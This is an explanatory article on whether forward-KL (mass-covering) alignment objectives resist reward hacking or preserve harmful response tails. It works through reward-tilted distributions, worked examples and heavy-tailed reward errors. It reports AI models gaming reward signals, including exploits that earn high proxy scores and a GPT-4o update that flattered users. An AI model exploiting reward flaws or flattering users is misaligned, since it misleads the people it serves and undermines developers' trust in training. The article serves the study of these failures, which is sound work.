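# Whether mass-covering alignment objectives resist reward hacking or preserve harmful tails

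## Reward models, the reward-tilted distribution and the two directions of KL divergence

Developers use alignment training to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers people helpfully and safely. Most methods score the model's responses and raise the probability of those that score well. A mass-covering alignment objective specifies a whole target distribution over responses, and its loss rises steeply when the model gives too little probability to any response in that target. Some researchers expect such objectives to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Others expect them to leave the model able to produce harmful responses. Both expectations rely on the same basic probability theory.

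### Policies, reward models and reward hacking

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers call the model undergoing alignment training the policy, written π. The base model, written π_ref, is the model before that training, usually after some supervised training on good example answers. Everything below applies to one prompt at a time, so the notation omits the prompt.

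Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers learn one from comparisons. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, describe the usual recipe. People look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, y_w, over the other, y_l. A second network, the reward model, gives each response a number r(y), and training adjusts it to minimize

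−log [ exp(r(y_w)) / (exp(r(y_w)) + exp(r(y_l))) ].

This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and it is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one.

The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the true reward is the quality or safety that developers want the score to measure. The two never match entirely. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call the reward model "always a proxy". The human judgements it is trained on are also noisy. They cite two projects in which pairs of annotators agreed on only 68% of comparisons in one and 72% in the other.

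Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through errors in the reward signal, without gaining true reward. Overoptimization is the stage of training or selection at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. Investigators traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage a playful style, tended to score responses with creature words above other responses to the same problem in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Mentions also rose at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt, and some goblin-heavy responses ended up in later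 training data. OpenAI does not call this reward hacking, but it fits the definition because the score rose with a word that nobody had set out to reward.

A similar mechanism had done more damage a year earlier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. In its early assessment, OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Most pre-launch tests had looked good, but OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout.

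### What KL-regularized training aims at

The simplest way to use a reward model is to maximize the average reward of the policy's own responses, E_π[r]. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that the optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place. This happens even if the reward is perfect. If the reward is a proxy, a response may score highest because of an error in the proxy.

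Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)).

It is an average of the log-ratio over responses that come from p, the distribution on the left. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when p and q are identical. Swapping the two arguments generally changes its value. The penalized objective is

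J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the coefficient β > 0, which researchers call the temperature, sets how much reward it takes to justify a departure from the base model.

The maximum of J has a closed form. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot raise J. The slope of J with respect to π(y) is r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, so this quantity must have the same value for every response. Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) times a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities sum to one:

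p*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

This is the reward-tilted distribution, which Lambert calls the "reward-tilted reference" in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. It is the base model's distribution with each probability multiplied by the exponentiated reward, then divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding the same number to every score changes Z but not p*, so p* is well defined even though a reward model trained on comparisons determines only the differences between scores.

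A smaller β tilts p* more strongly toward high-reward answers. Suppose the base model gives probability 0.9 to a plain answer with reward 0 and 0.1 to a better answer with reward 1. With β = 1, the better answer's weight grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its probability under p* is 0.23 after normalization. With β = 0.25, the factor is e⁴, about 55, and the probability is 0.86.

The same formula reveals something about the objective itself. Taking logarithms of p* and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(p*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Put that into J, and the base model cancels:

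J(π) = −β·KL(π‖p*) + β·log Z.

The last term does not depend on the policy, so raising J is the same as lowering the divergence between the policy and p*. In the example with β = 1, an unchanged base model has J = 0.100, the best attainable value is log Z ≈ 0.159, and the shortfall of 0.059 equals the base model's divergence from p*. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved the equivalence in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives it with the constant written out.

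So ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning already fits the reward-tilted distribution. Matching the distribution and maximizing the reward are opposites only when the KL term is absent or too small to matter, although they are often presented as rival philosophies. Korbak, Perez and Buckley more usefully distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Changing the divergence can fix a bad approximation but not a bad target.

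The exception matters in practice because several 2026 training recipes listed by Lambert leave out the penalty towards the base model, including those for GLM-5 and for the Kimi models from K2 to K3. Many of these systems learn from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests, which he considers much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. With β = 0, the formula for p* no longer applies, and training does differ from distribution matching. A very small β has nearly the same effect. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that common settings already specify a target with nearly all its mass in one place. At β = 0.001, a value the paper uses as an example, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000.

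An experiment that compares a distribution-matching method with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty therefore changes the target as well as the divergence. This confounds conclusions about reward hacking, because β has its own effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the reward after alignment strays further from its ideal value as the proxy's error grows and as the KL penalty shrinks.

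### Forward and reverse KL

Since KL divergence is not symmetric, there are two ways to measure how far a policy is from p*:

Forward KL: KL(p*‖π) = Σ_y p*(y)·log(p*(y)/π(y)).

Reverse KL: KL(π‖p*) = Σ_y π(y)·log(π(y)/p*(y)).

The identity above shows that KL-regularized reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL divergence. Here, "forward" and "reverse" refer to the divergence between the policy and p*, not to the penalty towards π_ref inside J. Reversing that penalty produces a different objective with a different optimum.

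Forward KL averages over the target's responses. If p* gives a response some probability and the policy gives it almost none, the ratio inside the logarithm is very large, which raises the loss. *TMPO* (2026), which introduces a method for aligning diffusion models, notes that this penalty goes to infinity as the policy's probability goes to zero. Researchers call this direction mass-covering because a policy can keep the loss low only by placing some probability everywhere the target does. The most familiar example is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of written answers. Lambert shows that its loss is, up to a constant, a forward KL from the distribution of those answers.

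Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy never gives contributes nothing, even if the target assigns it high probability. It heavily penalizes responses that the policy gives but the target almost rules out. It is called mode-seeking because a policy can keep it fairly low by concentrating on one mode (a cluster of similar, high-probability responses) and leaving out the others.

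Ji and colleagues use the textbook example of a target distribution with two separate peaks and a policy that can form only one. The reverse-KL fit sits on one of the peaks. The forward-KL fit stretches across both and places much of its probability between them, where the target has very little.

That picture holds only when the policy is too simple to match its target. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) state the general rule in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, for a family of divergences that includes both directions of KL. If some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the target exactly, every divergence in the family reaches its minimum of zero there. If no setting does, the best policy can depend strongly on the choice of divergence. They add that even when the optimum is the same, the loss surfaces differ, so gradient descent may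 find good solutions more easily under one divergence than another.

If the policy fits the reward-tilted distribution p* perfectly, forward and reverse KL give the same policy, with the same exploits and harmful responses. They can lead to different policies when the network cannot represent p*, the training samples reflect it incompletely, or training stops before the policy reaches it.

*TMPO* uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the error of an imperfect fit. If the forward KL is below δ, no single item's probability differs from its target value by more than √(δ/2). The paper presents this as a guarantee that standard reward maximization, with its reverse KL, cannot give. That seems to be an overstatement, since Pinsker's inequality holds for either order of the arguments, and a reverse KL below δ to the same target gives the same bound. The bound is also weak for safety purposes. If the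 target produces a harmful response once in a thousand draws, δ = 0.0002 still permits an error of 0.01, ten times that response's target probability.

The names "mass-covering" (forward KL) and "mode-seeking" (reverse KL) don't reliably predict what happens to a model with many modes. A mass-covering loss can preserve less of what the model already knows, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates with a policy that has an old mode and must learn a new one. The forward-KL fit pulls probability away from the old mode as it stretches towards the target, while the reverse-KL fit moves the new mode into place and leaves the old one undisturbed.

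### The two claims

The case for mass-covering objectives as a defence against reward hacking starts from the fact that reverse KL lets a policy drop parts of p*. Suppose the reward model overrates one narrow family of responses, so that this family forms a tall mode in p*. A policy fitted with reverse KL can concentrate on that family and abandon the ordinary good answers with little increase in loss. Under forward KL, the loss climbs as the ordinary answers lose probability, so the overrated family cannot displace them. The family gets roughly the share that p* assigns to it, which may be modest if β is not too small.

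Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, make this argument for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text in any order instead of writing from left to right. They say that reverse KL tends to match the dominant mode and neglect the others, "which may lead to reward hacking", so they train with forward KL instead. They acknowledge that the usual objective has the same optimum, so their method changes the divergence but keeps the target. Their headline results are accuracies on reasoning benchmarks, with gains of up to 39.63 percentage points over earlier reinforcement-learning methods for such models. The link to reward hacking is part of their motivation, but these results do not test it, because accuracy does not measure how often a policy exploits a faulty reward.

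Critics of mass-covering objectives focus on the low-reward tail. The factor exp(r/β) is never zero for a finite reward, so p* keeps some probability on every response the base model could already produce, including dangerous ones that the reward model scores badly. Forward KL then penalizes a policy for dropping any of them. A policy with limited capacity that tries to cover the whole target will also put probability on responses that have almost none under p*. Forward KL weights each response by p*(y), so it penalizes this misplaced probability only through what it takes away from other responses. The probability a trained policy gives to a set of responses beyond what the target gives that set is called excess mass. Even a small excess matters, because people sample a deployed model many times. A harmful response with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 63% chance of appearing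 at least once in a thousand independent draws.

Ji and colleagues argue that a forward-KL fit puts large mass in places that need not have high probability under the target. They make the same criticism of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their concern is the quality of responses in general, and they do not discuss harmful tails. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) argues that, in a simplified model with a fixed list of categories, reverse KL cuts the probability of categories that are unlikely under the target faster than forward KL does. If that carries over to language models, stopping training early would leave more of the unsafe tail in place with forward KL than with reverse KL.

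Critics raise two objections, and only the first, spill, is specific to forward KL. The second is that the target p* itself keeps some probability on dangerous responses. An exact reverse-KL fit would reproduce that probability too.

Two 2026 experiments on safety training offer early evidence that the target distribution matters. Both train a student model to match a safer teacher's distribution, and both compare forward and reverse KL. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), reverse KL was safer: on one set of multilingual attacks against Qwen-3-8B, 10.04% succeeded after reverse-KL training, compared with 12.79% after forward-KL training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports safety scores of 88.80 for forward KL and 88.48 for reverse KL, a gap too small to support a conclusion, and credits forward KL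 with "more aggressive suppression of harmful mass". This makes sense when the teacher refuses harmful requests, because covering its distribution means covering its refusals, though critics of mass-covering would predict the opposite. The harmful content in a reward-tilted target instead depends on the base model, the reward and β.

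## What the target distribution does to exploits and to unsafe responses

A perfect fit to the reward-tilted distribution p* gives the same policy under either direction of KL, so p* is the baseline for both claims about mass-covering objectives. Its factor exp(r/β) already determines how much probability goes to exploits (responses that the base model rarely gives and the reward model overrates) and to unsafe responses.

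### Four kinds of response

Suppose a base model responds to a prompt with a helpful answer 30% of the time, a plain one 63.9% of the time, an unsafe one 6% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The exploit might be an answer padded with phrases that happen to score well. The reward model correctly scores the first three at 2, 0 and −2. It scores the exploit at 6, although the exploit is worth no more than the plain answer.

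At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the four base probabilities by e² ≈ 7.4, 1, e⁻² ≈ 0.14 and e⁶ ≈ 403. The products are 2.217, 0.639, 0.008 and 0.403, which sum to Z = 3.267. Dividing each product by Z gives the β = 1 column of the table.

| Response | Proxy reward | True reward | Base model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2 | 2 | 30% | 54% | 68% | 9.1% |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 63.9% | 43% | 20% | 0.36% |
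| Unsafe | −2 | −2 | 6% | 1.5% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| Exploit | 6 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 12% | 91% |
| Mean proxy reward | | | 0.49 | 1.14 | 2.09 | 5.61 |
| Mean true reward | | | 0.48 | 1.06 | 1.35 | 0.18 |

Lowering β makes the unsafe response rarer and the exploit more common. Going from β = 2 to β = 1 cuts the unsafe response's share by a factor of six and multiplies the exploit's share by nine. At β = 0.5, the unsafe response almost never occurs, but nine in ten responses are exploits. The combined share of the two is lowest near β = 2.2, at about 2.8%.

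The percentages depend on the invented numbers, but lowering β always raises the probability of the highest-scoring response and reduces that of the lowest-scoring one. Responses in between can gain probability at first and then lose it. A response is more probable under p* than under the base model exactly when its reward exceeds β·log Z, which in this example is 0.81 for β = 2, 1.18 for β = 1 and 2.60 for β = 0.5. The helpful answer, with a reward of 2, exceeds this threshold at β = 2 and β = 1 but not at β = 0.5, because the exploit inflates Z.

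The last row shows overoptimization. As β decreases, true reward peaks just above β = 1 and falls below the base model's by β = 0.5, while proxy reward keeps rising. The argument that forward KL keeps an overrated family to its share under p* may well be right, but that share is 1.3% in one column and 91% in another.

### Unsafe responses that the reward model misses

The small unsafe shares in the table depend on the reward model giving the unsafe response a low score. If it scores that response at 0, the same as the plain answer, the unsafe share at β = 1 is 1.8%, about seven times the share in the table.

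The reason lies in the odds between two responses. Dividing p*(unsafe) by p*(plain) cancels Z and leaves

p*(unsafe)/p*(plain) = [π_ref(unsafe)/π_ref(plain)]·exp((r(unsafe) − r(plain))/β).

With equal rewards the exponential is 1, so the odds stay at 0.06/0.639, or about 0.094, for every β. The unsafe response still drops from 6% to 1.8% of the total, but only because the helpful answer and the exploit take a larger share. If the base model could give only plain and unsafe answers, the target would be identical to the base model, and a perfect fit would remove no harm.

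The target distribution can also amplify a harmful tail rather than just preserve it. If the reward model wrongly scores the unsafe response as helpful, giving it a 2, the response's share at β = 1 rises to 12%, twice its share under the base model.

The critics' worry about leftover harmful probability covers two different cases. When the reward model gives harmful responses low scores, their probability shrinks exponentially as β falls, though it never reaches zero. When the reward model misses the harm and scores a response the same as an ordinary answer, lowering β does not change the odds between them, though better detection would help. The same is true of any target that multiplies base probabilities by a function of the reward, because responses with equal scores get equal factors.

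### Heavy-tailed errors, and targets that do not exist

The exploit above scores 6. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens when there is no limit to how far a reward model can overrate a response. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error, and treat all three as random quantities over responses from the base model. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if

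e^(tx)·Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

In words, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed.

Their main theorem concerns a base model whose proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any reward level M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a divergence KL(π‖π_ref) below ε. The proof constructs this policy by raising the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, while keeping their relative odds. The mean reward goes up by roughly c or more, since each of those responses scores at least t. The divergence is about (c/t)·log(1/Pr(X > t)), where X is the base model's proxy reward. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

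Suppose the reward follows a power law, exceeding x with probability x⁻³ for every x above 1, so that it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion draws. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 15 to the mean reward and 0.15 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) to the KL. At a threshold of a million, raising the probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also adds about 15 to the mean reward, but only 0.0003 nats to the KL. With an exponential tail, the KL instead levels off near c as the threshold rises.

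If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base model cannot have a much better true reward. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this result, in which the proxy reward grows without limit but the true reward ends no higher than it started. The term comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

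The theorem implies that distribution matching has no valid target when the reward is heavy-tailed. The normalizing constant Z is the base model's average of exp(r/β), which is at least exp(x/β)·Pr(r > x) for every x. Under a heavy-tailed reward, this lower bound grows without limit as x increases, so Z is infinite for every β. As a result, p* is not a probability distribution that forward or reverse KL could fit, and the objective J has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues come close to this result in a proof about light tails, where they remark that exponentially tilting a heavy-tailed distribution gives an infinite mean. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note more generally that moment-generating functions may not exist in this setting, and Z is the reward's moment-generating function evaluated at 1/β.

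Real models have finite context windows, so their rewards have a maximum and Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues accept this and call a reward "effectively" heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. In that case p* exists, but a few extreme scores may determine where its mass lies, and a sample of feasible size from the base model might contain none of them.

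They also measured the reward tails of two open reward models of the time, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards for the Llama texts and the Pythia model's scores on random tokens both looked roughly normal, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an adversarial optimizer. The best sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the mean reward by only about 0.026.

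This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, and weaker evidence about anything else. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, and both reward models are small and old by 2026 standards. Kwa and colleagues prove that bad low-divergence policies exist, but leave open which policy training would find. They think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence would both grow during training.

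Light tails are not sufficient for safety either. The paper proves that true reward grows without bound as β goes to zero if the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already observed overoptimization in 2023, in reward models that presumably had light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because text that produces a large error also tends to be bad text. The four-response example has this structure, since its error is large exactly where the true reward is mediocre. Its rewards are bounded, so its tails are as light as possible, but the exploit still receives 91% of the target distribution's probability at β = 0.5.

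The effect of optimization depends more on how the tails of the true goal and the error compare than on either tail alone. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which optimization stays useful as long as the true goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. These results hold for specific families of distributions, so they can guide what to measure but are not a general law.

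Some researchers respond by changing the penalty, which changes the target distribution. Zhang and colleagues replace KL with a Rényi divergence. At order 2 this is log Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y), and the square heavily penalizes very large probability ratios. The two power-law policies above, whose KL divergences were 0.15 and 0.0003 nats, have order-2 Rényi divergences of 11.5 and 18.4. As the threshold rises, the Rényi divergence grows while KL vanishes. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps expected proxy reward finite for sub-Weibull tails, which can be heavier than exponential but are thinner than power-law tails. This result does not guarantee that true reward improves.

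Another replacement is the χ² divergence. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) contrasts the exponential reweighting that a KL penalty produces with the linear reweighting that a χ² penalty produces, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·r(y) for non-negative rewards. Adding 2 to every reward in the four-response example raises the lowest to zero, and linear reweighting then gives 48% helpful, 51% plain, 0.3% exploit and no unsafe responses. The exploit and unsafe shares are both smaller than under the β = 1 target, but the helpful share is also smaller, at 48% instead of 68%. A missed unsafe response would still keep its odds against a plain one.

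Hsu and colleagues recommend the linear rule only for some reward distributions. In their analysis, a strong tilt is better when rewards are light-tailed and a cautious one is better when they are heavy-tailed, so their method estimates the tail separately for each prompt. But they rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and by "heavy-tailed" they mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Their conclusions cannot be applied to the unbounded errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* without checking which definition is being used.

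### Where true reward turns down

Sampling from p* is normally impractical because Z sums over every possible response. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to approximate p* without any training. The method, best-of-Poisson, is a variant of best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-Poisson sets n to one plus a random number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.

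When each proxy reward is replaced with its percentile among the base model's responses, rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. In that case, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same mean proxy reward by at most 0.007 nats. Because their mean rewards match, this difference equals the reverse KL from best-of-Poisson to the tilted distribution, so the two distributions are nearly the same.

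The paper calls the setting at which overoptimization begins the hacking threshold. A toy case shows where this threshold comes from. The proxy reward is x, and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled to a maximum of 1. True reward therefore peaks at a proxy score of about 0.92 and falls to zero at a proxy score of 1. The mean true reward of best-of-n has a closed form. It is 0.19 for a single draw, peaks at 0.68 for 12 or 13 draws, and falls to 0.32 at 80. For the tilted distribution, the mean computed numerically peaks at about 0.67 near β = 0.07 and falls towards zero as β shrinks further.

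The mean true reward can change direction more than once as the tilt strengthens, so a theorem that Khalaf and colleagues also state is too strong as stated. It says that for any bounded true reward, the mean either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Take four responses with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and base probabilities in the ratio 1 : 10⁻¹ : 10⁻⁴ : 10⁻⁹. As β falls and the tilt strengthens, the mean true reward of the tilted distribution rises from 0.09 to 0.83, falls to 0.17 and rises again to 0.91. The error in the proof is that it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the tilt.

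The conclusion does hold for the tilted family when true reward rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases, as in the toy case and the four-response example. A developer who sees true reward decline can be sure of having passed the best setting only if there is a single peak.

One synthetic experiment used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, generated by a small Pythia model and scored by a reward model whose scores served as the true reward. A faulty proxy reversed the order of the top-scoring responses and left the rest unchanged. Best-of-n and best-of-Poisson both improved true reward at first and then reduced it. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, a softer version of best-of-n with a tuned temperature beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in expected reward from roughly 50 draws onwards.

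A second experiment used proxy reward models whose errors arose from training. The team took a dataset with 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, all scored by AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, and treated those scores as the truth. They trained much smaller proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, sometimes with 25% of the labels wrong. In some runs, true reward peaked and then fell. In others, the proxy scores conflicted with the true scores throughout, and the best policy was the base model. Finding the peak required the true scores, if only for a one-time calibration, because proxy reward rises both before and after it.

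These experiments don't carry over directly to p*, because best-of-n and best-of-Poisson use only the ranking of responses, whereas p* with raw scores depends exponentially on the gaps between scores. In the four-response example, best-of-8 is about as far from the base model as p* with β = 1 (0.94 nats against 0.91), but it returns the exploit only 0.8% of the time, compared with 12% for p*. An exploit with an outlying score is much more dangerous under an exponential tilt than under selection by rank. With a thousand draws, however, best-of-n returns the exploit 63% of the time.

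*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works out when the two distributions coincide. For continuous rewards, they are identical only if the reward has a maximum and the probability of scoring below a given level falls exponentially as that level drops below the maximum. The paper also proves that the gap per token goes to zero for very long outputs when the reward is a sum over adjacent pieces of text and the number of samples, n, grows exponentially with length. But the gap for the whole response can still be large, and no one draws exponentially many samples of a long answer. So although the results of Khalaf and colleagues are good evidence that the turn exists in distributions like p*, they are poor evidence about the β at which a given raw reward model will produce it.

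### How much a flawed reward model costs

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives an exact expression for the damage. Write r* for the true reward, r̃ for the proxy and N = r̃ − r* for the error on each response. Since exp(r̃/β) = exp(r*/β)·exp(N/β), the target built from the proxy is the ideal target tilted a second time, by the error. The paper states the loss in true reward as a covariance under the base model, and its formula simplifies to

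loss = −Cov(r*, w), with w = exp(N/β)/E[exp(N/β)],

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the ideal target. The error enters through an exponential, and β divides it. In the four-response example N is 6 for the exploit and 0 for everything else, so the second tilt multiplies the exploit's weight by 20 at β = 2, by 403 at β = 1 and by about 163,000 at β = 0.5. The resulting losses in true reward are 0.014, 0.19 and 1.74.

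An error that is the same for every response cancels out of the covariance, and errors unrelated to true reward do little harm on average. Some errors even help. A proxy that doubles every true reward has the same target as the true reward at half the β, so it reaches a higher true reward. The paper's general rule that larger errors and weaker KL penalties do more harm is reasonable for errors that favour bad responses, but the formula does not imply it for all errors.

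Average accuracy is a poor guide to the loss. The exploit in the example is so rare that the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's own responses is just 0.19, and a developer who validated it on ordinary samples would have seen almost nothing wrong. *Best-of-Tails* shows that the policy's average overestimate is at most this error times √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures the policy's divergence from the base model. At β = 0.5 that factor is about 29 and the overestimate is 5.4, almost the maximum the bound allows.

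Averaging several reward models can help. *Theoretical Limits* proves that when a model is aligned to the mean of n independently trained reward models, the gap between its true reward and the ideal shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, if the reward models are right on average about every response. Suppose three reward models each overrate a different exploit by 6. Their average overrates each exploit by 2, and at β = 0.5 the three exploits together take just under 1% of the target instead of 91%. If all three models overrate the same exploit by 6, averaging changes nothing. *Theoretical Limits* acknowledges that its proof leaves out this kind of systematic bias, which reward models trained on similar comparisons could easily share.

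The paper also describes how to forecast the behavior of p* before any training, by sampling responses from the base model, reweighting them by exp(r/β) and averaging any reward of interest, including a trusted measure of true reward if one exists. The estimates usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt, but took longer at small β. This is more reassuring for common responses than for exploits, which the samples can miss. In the four-response example, a thousand draws have a 37% chance of containing no exploit, and the forecast for β = 0.5 would then put the helpful answer's share at about 96% instead of the actual 9%.

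The same paper also compared real methods with the best proxy reward attainable at each divergence from the base model. It used a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and a safety task with Zephyr-7B, and varied n in best-of-n from 1 to 10,000. Best-of-n came close to the limit throughout, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, stayed well below it even after an extensive search over training settings. Best-of-n can come close to the limit without reproducing p*. In the four-response example, best-of-8 reaches 90% of the attainable proxy reward with a fifteenth of the exploits. PPO and GRPO both aim at the reward-tilted distribution when they include a KL penalty, but their shortfall shows that neither reached it in these experiments.

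## What each divergence charges for missing and for leftover probability

PPO and GRPO ended well short of the attainable limit in those experiments, and the direction of the KL divergence matters only when the fit is imperfect, as it was there. A policy can miss p* by giving some responses too little probability or others too much. Forward and reverse KL penalize these two errors very differently.

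### Two cells

Take any set S of responses, for instance all the unsafe ones. Let a be the probability that p* gives to S, and b the probability that the policy gives to it. Every response lies either in S or outside it, so the forward KL splits into

KL(p*‖π) = a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) + remainder.

The remainder measures errors in the relative odds of responses within S and within its complement. It is never negative, and it is zero if the policy gets those odds right. The other two terms are therefore the lowest forward KL that any policy with share b can reach. For reverse KL, a and b trade places:

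KL(π‖p*) = b·log(b/a) + (1 − b)·log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) + remainder.

Forward KL thus weights the first logarithm by a, while reverse KL weights it by b. *FlowCPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, treats this as the key difference.

The table gives the penalties in nats with no remainder. The last three rows use the exploit's share of p* in the four-response example at β = 1.

| Error | Target share a | Policy share b | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
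|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover unsafe mass | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| The same, rarer in the target | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.010 | 0.22 |
| Missed exploit | 12.35% | 10⁻⁶ | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| Overshoot | 12.35% | 90% | 1.66 | 1.57 |
| Near-total collapse | 12.35% | 99.9% | 5.68 | 2.08 |

Forward KL penalizes leftover unsafe mass only for the probability it takes away from everything else. As the target's unsafe mass a goes to zero, with the model's unsafe mass b held fixed, this penalty approaches −log(1 − b), or about b when b is small. For b = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.010 nats, or 0.0001 nats per token over a 100-token answer, which could easily be lost in training noise. The reverse-KL penalty grows without limit, like b·log(1/a).

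Reverse KL has this advantage only where the target gives the responses almost no probability. In the four-response example at β = 1, p* gives the unsafe response 0.25%. If the policy still gives it the base model's 6%, the penalty is 0.051 nats under forward KL and 0.135 under reverse KL, a ratio of less than three. If the reward model misses the harm and scores the response like a plain answer, the target probability is 1.8% and the penalties are 0.021 and 0.031. So reverse KL penalizes leftover probability on a harmful response much more than forward KL does when the reward model has caught the harm, but only slightly more when it has missed it.

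The order reverses for missing probability, which forward KL penalizes more heavily. As b goes to zero, the forward-KL penalty grows like a·log(1/b) without limit, while the reverse-KL penalty never exceeds −log(1 − a), which is 0.13 nats for the exploit. The penalty for a policy that has never learned the exploit is therefore ten times as large under forward KL. The loss does not distinguish the target's exploits from good answers that the base model rarely gives, so minimizing forward KL means learning both.

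Forward and reverse KL penalize overshoot almost equally until the policy has nearly abandoned the other responses. For small errors in either direction, both penalties are close to (b − a)²/(2a(1 − a)), and they are still nearly equal when the policy gives the exploit 90% probability. At 99.9%, the forward KL penalty is almost three times the reverse KL penalty. As the exploit's probability approaches 100%, forward KL goes to infinity, while reverse KL approaches log(1/0.1235), or 2.09.

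### Policies that cannot match the target

Suppose the policy can produce only one of the four types of response, but matches the relative probabilities in p* within that type. Its reverse KL is then log(1/p*(type)), which is lowest for the type with the largest share of p*. At β = 1 that is the helpful answer, with a reverse KL of 0.39 nats compared with 2.09 for the exploit. At β = 0.5 it is the exploit, with 0.10 nats compared with 2.40 for the helpful answer. As β falls, the best choice changes from the helpful answer to the exploit at β = 4/log(300), or about 0.70.

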